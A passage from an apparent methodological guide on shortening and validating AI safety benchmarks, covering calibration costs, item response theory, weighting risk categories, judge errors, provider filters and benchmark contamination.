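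Calibrating AIR-Bench 2024 with 50 models takes 50 × 5,694 = 284,700 responses. If each later model answers six items instead of 5,694, it saves 5,688 responses, so the savings match the responses used for calibration after about 50 more models. That number would be almost the same with a 50-item test. Calibrating with 100 models, which is safer for a two-parameter model, would double the number of later models needed to about 100.

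Balkır and colleagues report a break-even point of about 70 model evaluations. This fits their design, which used 68 full runs for calibration (17 models at four temperature settings each).

All these figures assume that the alternative is a full run. The general formula is:

break-even = calibration responses / (length of the alternative test − length of the adaptive test)

On AIR-Bench, the 38 random items from the previous section ranked models slightly better than six items chosen adaptively. The adaptive test uses only 32 fewer responses per model than the random sample, so it would have to be run on about 8,900 models to save as many responses as its calibration requires. Calibration is therefore not worthwhile for a rough ranking on AIR-Bench.

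Calibration needs no new responses if the results already exist, as they did for the four benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues took from HELM Safety. The same is true for a developer who has already run the full benchmark on earlier models. Keeping the parameters current still costs money. Adding ten new models a year to the AIR-Bench calibration takes 56,940 responses, the same number as ten full runs.

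### Choosing a method

Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive tests when efficiency and accurate ranking matter most, and fixed subsets when simplicity and comparability matter most. Their results and those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also support using a simple random sample for many text benchmarks. The case for adaptive testing is strongest when each response is expensive, as with agent tasks or human judges, or when a developer tests many checkpoints that differ widely in ability. Such a project should still try adaptive testing on held-out models first, because neither safety study tested agents or checkpoints.

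| Method | Best suited to | Needed beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | Category profiles, rare failures and scores that readers will compare with published ones | Nothing | Highest cost, and often still too few items for narrow categories or very rare failures |
| Random sample | One-off scores, rough rankings and models unlike earlier ones | Nothing | Needs more items than a well-chosen short test |
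| Fixed subset | Repeated rankings, public leaderboards and fast parallel runs | Full results from many earlier models | Some items are too easy or too hard for each model |
| Adaptive test | Repeated tests with expensive responses, and checkpoints of very different ability | Full results from about 100 models, and software that chooses items during the test | Slow rounds, different items for each model and harder reproduction |

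## Weighting items, risk categories and benchmarks in a total

Every method for shortening a benchmark is meant to reproduce some total, usually the plain average over all items. That average weights each category by its number of items. Suppose a benchmark has 90 items on fraud and 10 on self-harm, and a model scores 0.95 on fraud and 0.40 on self-harm. Averaging over items gives fraud nine times the weight of self-harm, so the total is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. Averaging the two category scores weights them equally and gives 0.675.

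Equal category weights also make this total less precise, because half of it depends on ten responses. The 95% margin of error is about ±5 points for the item average and about ±15 for the category average. An evaluator who wants a small category to count for more should first write more items for it.

In *AIR-BENCH Live*, as in AIR-Bench 2024, the weight of a broad category increases with the number of narrow categories it contains. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.60 overall and Kimi K2 scores 0.58. If the 43 broad categories in the published results are weighted equally, Kimi leads with 0.58 to Gemini's 0.56.

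The needs of a particular user can change a ranking much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.89 overall, 0.29 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But both models score only 0.21 on automated decision-making, and Gemini leads by 0.56 to 0.42 on advice in heavily regulated industries. A bank that wanted refusals in those two categories would have no reason to prefer Claude Haiku 4.5.

The total for a suite of benchmarks also depends on how each benchmark is weighted. Of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, only OR-Bench-Hard tests purely for over-refusal. It has 1,318 of the 5,067 items, so it makes up 26% of an average over items but 12.5% of an average over benchmarks.

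### Discrimination, severity and frequency

An evaluator can deliberately give more weight to items that separate models well, items about more serious harms, or requests that users often make. IRT already weights items by discrimination, which helps with ranking. But if every model refuses a request for help with a nerve agent, that item has no value for ranking, even though it may be the request that a developer's model must never fulfil.

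Severity and frequency conflict too, because the gravest requests are usually rare. Here is an invented comparison of two models:

| Kind of request | Model X fails | Model Y fails | Severity weight | Frequency weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2% | 0% | 100 | 1 |
| Fraud | 10% | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Risky legal advice | 30% | 40% | 1 | 100 |

With equal weights, X fails 14% of the time and Y fails 20%, so X looks safer. Weighting by severity makes Y look safer, at 2.2% against 3.0% for X. Weighting by frequency makes X look safer again, at 28% against 38% for Y. The product of the two weights is 100 for every row, so weighting by both gives the same result as equal weights.

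Safety engineering's standard definition of risk is severity times likelihood, and Yu and colleagues recommend it for AI benchmarks. It suits harms that a company can tolerate at some low rate, but not a harm that must never happen, because with any finite weight, good results elsewhere can make up for a failure. A developer can instead put the items that test for such harms in a separate list that the model has to pass in full, whatever its total.

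### How suites treat severity

Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Only 14 of those 36 justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

Severity can still affect a total by accident. Stewart and colleagues report that HELM Safety's headline figure is a mean of five benchmark scores. If each benchmark counts equally, a failure on one of the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests lowers the total about ten times as much as a failure on one of the 995 prompts in Anthropic Red Team. SimpleSafetyTests concerns severe harms, so the extra weight may be welcome, but it comes from the benchmark's small size.

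Some newer benchmarks rate the severity of each request. For *MME-Safety* (2026), which combines images with text, GPT-4o rated the harm behind each request from 0 to 10. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm; 4 to 6 mean irreversible harm short of death; and 7 to 10 mean lethal or catastrophic harm. Disguised versions of a request get the same rating as the plain version because the intended harm is the same.

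Such ratings are risky as weights because the steps between levels may not be equal. If an evaluator added them up, three failures at level 3 would count for more than one failure at level 8, even though a level 8 failure could mean a death. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert a four-step scale into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. With these weights, one failure at the top level counts as much as ten at the lowest harmful level.

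A request and its response can also differ in severity. A model may answer a question about explosives with a vague paragraph and a question about fraud with a working plan. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a reasoning model graded the harm of each response as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on both severity and likelihood. On malicious prompts, the paper's new training method shifted responses from high toward low harm, an improvement that a pass rate alone could fail to show.

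*Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a seven-step scale for harm to the person who asks for advice, from negligible consequences to death or complete financial ruin. It rates the response's warnings and safeguards on a separate scale. A harm scale like this suits a product that gives advice on money or health, but would be a poor fit for questions about weapons, where other people suffer the harm.

Weighting by category can also give a response the wrong weight. *AILuminate* assumes that an unsafe response belongs to the same hazard category as its prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads the model to help with a crime instead, the failure still counts as defamation. If crime had a higher severity weight, the total would understate the harm.

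### Weighting by how often users ask

A user who wants to know how often a product will cause harm can multiply the failure rate for each kind of request by its share of real queries. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with AIR-Bench 2024 refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and queries from WildChat:

| Kind of content | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
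| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column is recalculated because the figures Yu and colleagues give, about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, don't follow from their own refusal rates and query shares.

Sexual content accounts for about 85% of the estimated failures, although the model refuses it more reliably than violence. Self-harm accounts for about 0.1%, so a total weighted only by frequency would hardly change if the model got much worse at handling self-harm. The estimate assumes that the model fails on real queries as often as on benchmark prompts, but many WildChat queries about sex are probably much milder than the ones in AIR-Bench.

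Frequency weights can reflect a product's popularity. In the mental-health benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yu and colleagues still estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they assume that ChatGPT has 59% of the users and Claude has 3%. This estimate is useful to a health authority deciding where to act first, but someone choosing between the two models needs one that assumes the same number of users for both.

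For some harms, money can serve as a common unit. Yu and colleagues multiply GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench's copyright items by rough estimates of relevant queries, lawsuits and damages. They estimate an expected liability of around $10,000 for a platform with 3.6 million queries a year. Higher damages or a much larger platform could raise this a hundredfold or more, so the figure is useful only for setting rough priorities.

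### Evidence against a single safety scale

The choice of weights would matter little if all safety benchmarks ranked models in nearly the same order. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied factor analysis to the estimated abilities of 134 models on each of their eight benchmarks. This method finds a small number of underlying scales, or factors, that can reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explains 47% of the variance between models, two explain 69%, and three explain 77%.

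The analysis uses three factors, although the criteria for choosing that number didn't fully agree. The comparative fit index, which should be at least 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the factor of the same rank in random data. One version kept three factors and another kept two. The root mean square error of approximation never met its usual standard for a close fit.

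Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted IRT models with several abilities directly to the items. The model with two abilities had the best BIC. Adding a second ability improved predictions for held-out language models the most, adding a third improved them less than half as much, and adding a fourth much less again. The data therefore rule out a single scale but, as the researchers acknowledge, don't clearly show whether there are two abilities or three.

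| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

The factor names may be misleading. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, so "truthfulness" is an odd label for what it shares with TruthfulQA. The "contextual harm" factor includes AdvBench, which contains blunt requests with little context. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two benchmarks that the researchers scored by searching for stock phrases, so this factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Rescoring both with a language-model judge would test this.

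The correlations between safety benchmarks are evidence against combining them on a single scale. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so a suite that averages them counts much the same behaviour twice. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal. AHB and TruthfulQA are also negatively correlated, at −0.56. In a post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest checking whether a benchmark measures anything the suite doesn't already capture before adding it.

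Spagliardi and colleagues reached a similar view without a factor analysis. They didn't validate one safety benchmark against another, as researchers do with capability tests, because safety benchmarks target different harms rather than a common ability.

### Reversing the over-refusal score

Averaging benchmarks that pull in opposite directions makes a total harder to estimate from few items. A strict model gains points on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and loses them on OR-Bench-Hard, so the models' totals end up close together. If each of the three scores has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is 3 plus twice the sum of their correlations:

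3 + 2 × (0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) = 1.9

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a model earns a point for refusing a harmless request, changes the signs of two correlations:

3 + 2 × (0.89 + 0.77 + 0.67) = 7.7

The totals are now spread about twice as widely, with the same sampling error. This should raise a rank agreement of 0.79 to about 0.93, according to the formula for the correlation between measured and true scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it rose from 0.79 to 0.96 with 25 adaptively chosen items.

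Reversing OR-Bench-Hard also helped with a total over all eight benchmarks, raising rank agreement from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random items. Without the reversal, choosing the items adaptively raised agreement only to 0.79, and none of the selection methods tested gained as much as the reversal did. Combining the reversal with adaptive selection gave 0.92.

However, the reversed total ranks models by strictness, not overall safety. A model that refused everything would get a perfect 1. Suppose model P refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model Q refuses 85% and answers 90%. A plain average of the two scores gives P 0.775 and Q 0.875. If the over-refusal score is reversed, so that refusing harmless requests raises the total, P gets 0.675 and Q gets 0.475. P then ranks first, partly because it refuses more harmless requests.

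Reversal therefore makes sense for a developer who wants to find out with few items whether a new checkpoint has become stricter, but not for a leaderboard that buyers use to choose the best model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a total with conflicting directions as incoherent. That is fair if the total is meant to measure one trait, but people often combine qualities that conflict, as when a car buyer weighs price against comfort. An evaluator who wants such a total can sample each benchmark separately and combine the scores with chosen weights, though the ranking will take more items.

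### Mixed signals within one benchmark

Even a single benchmark's score can combine different abilities. Ai2's BenchMIRT analysis found two main abilities, safety and general reasoning, without using labels for what each benchmark was meant to measure. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for over-refusal. Results on the harmful prompts were more closely related to safety, and results on the harmless ones to general reasoning. The harmless prompts make up only 11% of the weight in a plain average, so a model that refused every prompt would still score 0.89.

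Ai2's results also give reason to doubt that some benchmarks belong in a safety total. BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, because models score higher on it when they don't know the answers. If a suite averaged the two, better general reasoning would tend to raise a model's BBQ score and lower its WMDP score.

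These abilities depend on which benchmarks Ai2 included. Six of the 16 were reasoning tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included none, so their analysis was unlikely to find a separate reasoning factor. This may be why over-refusal items looked like the opposite of strictness in their study but like a reasoning test in Ai2's. All of Ai2's models also date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may show a different pattern.

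HarmBench also mixes types of items, with 199 direct requests, 99 requests with added context and 100 copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues compared IRT models with one ability and with three on these items. The three-ability model predicted held-out responses better, with a log-loss (a measure of error) of 0.258 against 0.322 for the best one-ability model. The direct and contextual abilities correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated at only 0.45 with the direct ability and 0.60 with the contextual one. After the researchers removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, though the gain was small (0.278 against 0.293).

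Combining different kinds of requests in one score may make it look as if one company's models have a particular weakness. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability, the two groups still performed differently on 13 items. Matching them separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests left only one such item. This evidence is tentative because the comparison included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and separate matching can also hide real differences.

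### Separate scores and a single total

Separate scores let readers see conflicts that a total hides, and they let a clinic and a bank apply different weights to the same results. They also don't require many items, since three tests of 25 items gave useful estimates of the three factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any total. For most safety suites, this means reporting at least one score for refusing harmful requests and another for answering harmless ones.

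A total is still useful because a buyer has to choose one model. Without published weights, each reader will weigh the separate scores informally, and probably inconsistently. A plain average can also predict well. In Ai2's tests, it was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on randomly held-out questions, although BenchMIRT was better at predicting individual answers (79% correct, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's benchmark average).

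The sensible default is to publish the separate scores first and add a total only with its weights. If one model does at least as well as another on every score, no positive weights can put it behind. Otherwise, the evaluator can report the weight at which the order changes. If w is the weight on refusing harmful requests, model P beats model Q when

0.95w + 0.60(1 − w) > 0.85w + 0.90(1 − w)

This is true only when w is greater than 0.75, so a buyer should prefer P only if refusing harmful requests matters more than three times as much as answering harmless ones.

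## Checking a shortened test before relying on it

A shortened test estimates the result of the full benchmark. Most published evidence for such tests comes from models similar to those used to build the tests. An evaluator can run the first two groups of checks below with a stored response matrix. The later checks need new judge calls, new responses or repeated runs over several months.

### Newer models and other developers

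Both main safety studies split their models at random into calibration and held-out groups, which puts closely related models in both. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 are Qwen models from Alibaba. A random held-out quarter would contain about nine of them, leaving 27 in the calibration group used to select the items. A model from a new developer has no such closely related models in the calibration group. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that item parameters are specific to the models used to estimate them, not intrinsic to the items.

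The best evidence on how much this matters comes from capability tests. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a full score from 50 items on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. With random splits, ten of the methods beat the plain average of a random sample on more than half of the benchmarks. Fitting a ridge regression to 50 random items cut the average error by 37%, and the main version of tinyBenchmarks cut it by 30%.

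The researchers then calibrated on the weaker models and tested on the best ones, which is closer to how developers use benchmarks. Most of the methods no longer beat the plain average. On the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, for example, a regression calibrated on models with less than 80% accuracy still worked well for similar models, but its estimates got much worse for more accurate ones.

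These methods use older models' results to find which results tend to go together, and a new model may not follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors were smaller when a model's answers resembled those of the older models used for calibration. The plain average of a random sample was less accurate for such models, but its error didn't depend on this resemblance.

Zhang and colleagues split the models by accuracy, not by date or developer. A new safety model could differ in other ways, for example because its developer now allows legal advice. An evaluator should therefore try at least three splits:

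- calibrate on models released before a certain date and test on later ones;
- leave out each developer in turn;
- leave out the models with the highest safety scores.

The short test fails this check if its error is larger than that of a random sample of the same length, or if its errors for new models all have the same sign. If a test underestimates every recent model's score by five points, it may rank those models correctly among themselves but place them too low against older ones.

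One method in the study beat the plain average even for models better than the calibration models. It is called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), and its formula can be written as:

estimated score = average predicted result on all items + (actual score on the sample − average predicted result on the sample)

This is the same correction an evaluator can use for an inexpensive judge, with predictions from older models replacing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the predictions average 72% on the full benchmark and 70% on 50 random items, and the new model passes 80% of those 50. The estimate is 72 + (80 − 70) = 82%. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise, but the correction keeps them from biasing it.

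The gain depends on how well the predictions match the new model's results. The method needs up to about 25% fewer items than the plain average when the correlation is 0.5, but about 4% fewer when it is 0.2. The method also requires a random sample, so an evaluator can't apply it directly to a subset of the most informative items.

### Signs that the item parameters are unreliable

A test that uses IRT can also fail because its estimates are poor. Jiang and colleagues compared four estimation tools used in recent studies across 18,000 simulated conditions, with item parameters and model abilities based on six real benchmarks. Classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster tools could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. A saturated safety benchmark often has both problems, because few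 models have been tested and most of them score close to the maximum.

The failure is easy to see in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), which includes a two-parameter fit to only 15 models. The fit did not converge, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, when most should lie between about −3 and 3. The resulting ranking still had a correlation of 0.986, so high rank agreement doesn't show that the item parameters are usable. The paper cites a traditional recommendation of at least 200 test-takers for a two-parameter model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came close to that number, while Spagliardi and colleagues had between 29 and 82 models per benchmark.

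Translated benchmarks need their own check. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports 159 IRT fits to versions of benchmarks in different languages. Difficulty was the most consistent item property across languages, and discrimination was less consistent than the chance of guessing correctly. This is a problem for subsets chosen by Fisher information, which depends on the square of discrimination. Before using an English subset in Japanese, an evaluator should compare it with random Japanese items on several models.

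### What an agreement of 0.90 can hide

Spagliardi and colleagues measured rank agreement on ten held-out models at a time and used 0.90 as their target. Here is an invented result that meets it:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the full benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Place on the short test | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

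For ten models without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6S/990, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 16 and the correlation is 0.903. But the safest model has dropped to fourth, so a buyer who shortlists the top three would miss it.

The published figures are also averages over 70 to 100 random splits. If the true correlation is 0.90, a single group of ten models can easily give a correlation between about 0.6 and 0.98. Averaging removes much of this noise, but the splits reuse the same models. On SafetyBench and WMDP, which have 29 models each, every model appears in a test group about 24 to 34 times. The average is therefore weak evidence about models unlike those 29.

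Agreement also depends on how much the models differ. If a short test reaches 0.90 on a varied group, the formula for the correlation between measured and true scores gives about 0.72 for a group with half the spread. This matters to buyers because their candidates are usually all fairly good. The evaluator should recalculate agreement using held-out models that score similarly to the real candidates.

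Checking pairs of models is more useful in practice than computing a single correlation. For every pair of held-out models, the evaluator records the gap between their scores on the full test and whether the short test ranks them in the same order. The short test might order 99% of pairs correctly when the gap is ten points, but only 65% when it is two. A buyer who needs to separate two close candidates would then know that the short test isn't enough.

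### Scores, profiles and rare failures

A shortened test can rank models well and still give inaccurate scores. The 25-item test of refusal strictness by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a rank agreement of 0.94 and a typical error of 4.7 points. A model that scores 93% on the full test could easily get an estimate of 88% or 98%. A developer who has to show that a model reaches 90% would need a longer test. The developer should also check the error near that threshold, because it may be larger there than the average over all models.

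For a profile, the evaluator can simulate a failure by changing every result in one risk category to 0 in a held-out model's row of the response matrix, then recalculating the short test's estimate. If the estimate barely changes, the short test would miss a model that had lost all its safeguards in that category.

A short test will often fail this check. An average third-level category in AIR-Bench 2024 has 127 of the 5,694 items. A random sample of 38 items, which is enough for a good ranking, has about a 42% chance of containing none from that category. Even on the full benchmark, failing every item in the category would lower the score by at most 2.2 points. An evaluator who cares about a category therefore has to set a minimum number of items for it.

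Estimating rare failure rates requires a separate, larger set of items. The 3/n bound on the failure rate applies only to random, independent items, so it doesn't hold for a perfect result on a subset chosen for how informative its items are.

Passing all these checks shows only that the short test reproduces the full benchmark. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Other benchmarks may also rank the same models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues compared agent benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of only 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no overall agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

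### Errors by the judge

Running the same test twice gives a first idea of how noisy its results are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that typically 2.8% of results changed on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA. These rates include more than judge error, because requests may go to a different provider and the model may word its response differently. On TruthfulQA, the judge applies a cutoff to its similarity scores, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail.

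To separate these causes, the evaluator can score the same stored responses twice, so that any differences come from the judge alone. Collecting new responses and scoring them the same way shows the total variation. If the judge is stable but the total variation is high, a better judge won't fix the problem, and the evaluator may need several responses per item.

Variation in the judge's verdicts may be worse in a short test than in the full benchmark, because rules such as DISCO tend to select items that the judge scores erratically. Selecting items by Fisher information gives more protection, since random verdicts weaken the link between a model's ability and passing, which lowers an item's discrimination. With few calibration models, though, a noisy item can still get a high discrimination estimate by chance.

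A simple check is to rescore the responses to the selected items and see whether their verdicts change more often than those for unselected items. Twenty-five items and 20 models give 500 responses, which cost little to rescore with a language-model judge. Items near a 50% pass rate tend to include more borderline responses, so the fairest comparison is with unselected items that have similar pass rates. If 12% of verdicts change on the selected items and 4% on the comparison items, the selection has favoured items with noisy scores.

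Rescoring doesn't reveal a consistent bias. If a judge treats every long answer as harmful, it will give the same verdicts each time, and the item may seem to separate models very well when it is only separating them by answer length. To find such errors, people have to read some of the responses to the selected items without seeing the verdicts.

Judge errors matter most when a model has to meet a fixed limit. If p is the true share of harmful responses, the share that the judge flags is:

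flagged share = (share of harmful responses caught × p) + (share of safe responses wrongly flagged × (1 − p))

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 5% and the judge flags 6.5% of responses. If the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, the true failure rate is about 4.0%, and the model passes. If it wrongly flags only 1% of safe responses, the true rate is about 6.2%, and the model fails.

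People have to estimate those error rates from labelled examples. If the judge wrongly flags 6 of 200 safe responses, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The true failure rate could then be between 0.1% and 5.8%, even if everything else were known exactly. More human labels would narrow that range, but thousands more judged responses wouldn't.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a significance test for certifying models with an imperfect judge. The test did considerably better than conventional testing in some conditions, but a significant gap separated the other approaches from the ideal case, in which the judge's error rates are known. The method handles only pass-or-fail verdicts and relies on normal approximations.

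The paper also calls for choosing the judge on different data from that used to certify the model. If an evaluator tries five judges and keeps the one that does best on a set of labelled responses, its score on that set will probably overstate its accuracy. Using the same set to certify a model would make a false pass more likely. For a shortened test, the labels should come from responses to the selected items, because a judge that is accurate on blunt requests and clear refusals may make more mistakes on borderline ones.

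### Provider filters and changing services

A safety score may measure a provider's filter instead of the model. In the *AIR-BENCH Live* evaluation, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores. Filters blocked every prompt to these two models, so their scores don't measure how either would have responded.

The two perfect scores may come from filters that also block harmless requests. In the automated decision-making category, nine of the other twelve models scored below 0.10, and a filter that blocks all such requests might block many ordinary customers too. Alternatively, the provider may have restricted the account after a long series of harmful prompts. Naphade did not measure how often the filters block harmless requests. Sending harmless prompts, such as those in XSTest, through the same account during the same run would help show how often this happens.

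An evaluator should record prompts that a filter blocks separately from prompts that the model refuses. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful prompts, and the model refuses 30 of the remaining 40. The service has a safety score of 0.90, while the model has a score of 0.75 on the prompts that reached it. The service's score is useful to someone buying the service, but a developer comparing two versions of the model needs the model's score, preferably measured with the filter switched off, because the 40 prompts that got past the filter may be unusually mild or well disguised.

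Blocked prompts should also stay out of the calibration data. A model that passes every item doesn't help rank the others, but it raises every item's pass rate. Adding two such models would change an item's result from 6 passes out of 12 to 8 out of 14. Because the filter causes the extra passes, they don't help estimate how the item works on models.

A service can change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one service's results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those of two months earlier, compared with about 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. If an evaluator compares a new short test with an old full run, such a change can look like an error in the short test. The two tests should use the same model version and provider and be run within a few days of each other.

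### A small public subset ages quickly

A short public test is easier to train on than the benchmark it came from. If a developer trains a model to pass ten items it used to fail in a 38-item subset, its score on the subset rises by 26 percentage points, but its score on all 5,694 items of AIR-Bench 2024 rises by less than 0.2 points unless the training also helps with other items. This can also happen by accident, because public prompts can end up in training data.

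| Protection | What it helps with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the items | Training on an earlier subset | Later subsets may contain less informative items |
| Hiding some items | Training on public items | Outsiders can't inspect the test |
| Periodic full runs | Old subsets that no longer match the full benchmark | Highest cost, and no help if the whole benchmark has leaked |
| Recalibration | Old item parameters and new kinds of models | Needs new results and items that link the old and new scales |

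Rotation works best with random samples. If every base prompt in AIR-Bench 2024 has two rewordings, the benchmark can supply 49 samples of 38 items without reusing a base prompt. A subset of the most informative items is harder to replace. Spagliardi and colleagues found that AIR-Bench has a limited number of highly discriminating items, so a second or third subset would probably separate models less well than the first. Rotation also gives little protection if all the items are public and a developer trains on the whole benchmark.

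Hidden items let an evaluator look for signs that a model was trained on the public ones. If a model does much better on the public items than on comparable hidden ones, and older models show no such gap, it may have trained on the public set. The comparison needs many items. For a model that scores near 0.9, the gap between its scores on 50 public and 50 hidden items has a margin of error of about ±12 points, which falls to about ±6 points with 200 of each. Hidden items don't stay entirely secret, since a provider can see any prompt the evaluator sends to its service.

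Running the full benchmark periodically is the most direct check, and for text benchmarks it is often affordable. With the prices and assumptions used earlier, a full run of AIR-Bench 2024 on Claude Opus 5.5 costs at most about $122 before human review. An evaluator could run the short test on every checkpoint and the full benchmark on every release. The full results also provide new calibration data. It also makes sense to run the full benchmark when a new model's score on the short test differs clearly from its score on a fresh random sample of items.

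### Recalibrating without losing old scores

Ability estimates from before and after recalibration may not be comparable, because the ability scale has no natural zero. Suppose 50 older models have an average ability of 0, and an evaluator adds 50 newer models with an average ability of 1 on the same scale. Refitting sets the average of all 100 models to 0, so the estimate for an older model with an ability of 0.5 drops to about 0, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

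To prevent this, an evaluator can keep some items, called anchors, in both the old and the new tests. *Growing Pains*, by Habba and colleagues (2026), describes a procedure for benchmark suites that grow over time. The researchers first estimate the anchors' parameters by fitting the original datasets together on a set of reference models. When they add a dataset, they estimate its items' parameters but hold those of all earlier anchors fixed. This puts the new items on the old scale, and responses to the accumulated anchors can predict performance on the full suite.

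Another approach fits each period separately and then converts the new scale to the old one:

ability on the old scale = A × ability on the new scale + B

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) first removes anchors with unstable estimates. It then chooses A and B so that the remaining anchors' curves from the two periods match as closely as possible, giving more weight to anchors with more responses. The uncertainty in A and B is carried into the final results.

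A leaked anchor can distort the conversion. Suppose three anchors had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the old fit and −1.5, −0.5 and −1 in the new one. The first two dropped by 0.5 and the third by 2, probably because newer models have trained on it. Adding 0.5 to everything on the new scale would correct for the first two, but averaging all three gives a shift of 1.0, which makes every new model look half a unit safer than it is. An evaluator should therefore compare the anchors with one another and investigate any that moved much more than the rest. Holding old parameters fixed carries a similar risk, because a leaked anchor would keep its old, higher difficulty.

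Anchors can't measure a model that passes nearly all of them. When a model falls outside the range of the reference models, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) generates new items near that model's limit to extend the same scale. This is more useful for a saturated benchmark than refitting the old items, but the new items still need human review. The paper keeps an anchor only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. This rule discards requests that every reference model refuses, so these have to stay in a separate test for rare failures.

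### What to report

Others can repeat most of these checks if they have the results for each item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such data are essential for a rigorous science of AI evaluation. But publishing them shows developers which items matter most for a ranking. A reasonable compromise is to release the results for a subset once it is retired and give outside auditors earlier access.

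A report on a shortened test should include:

- the version of the full benchmark, the number of items and the rule for selecting them;
- the number, developers and release dates of the calibration and held-out models;
- the error and rank agreement next to those of random samples of the same length, with separate figures for the newest models;
- the smallest gap in full scores at which the test reliably puts two models in the right order;
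- the judge's version and instructions, its agreement with people on the selected items, and how often its verdicts change;
- the model version, provider and test dates, with the shares of harmful and harmless prompts that a filter blocked;
- the categories and rare failures that the short test can't assess;
- the dates of the last full run and recalibration, and which items are public.
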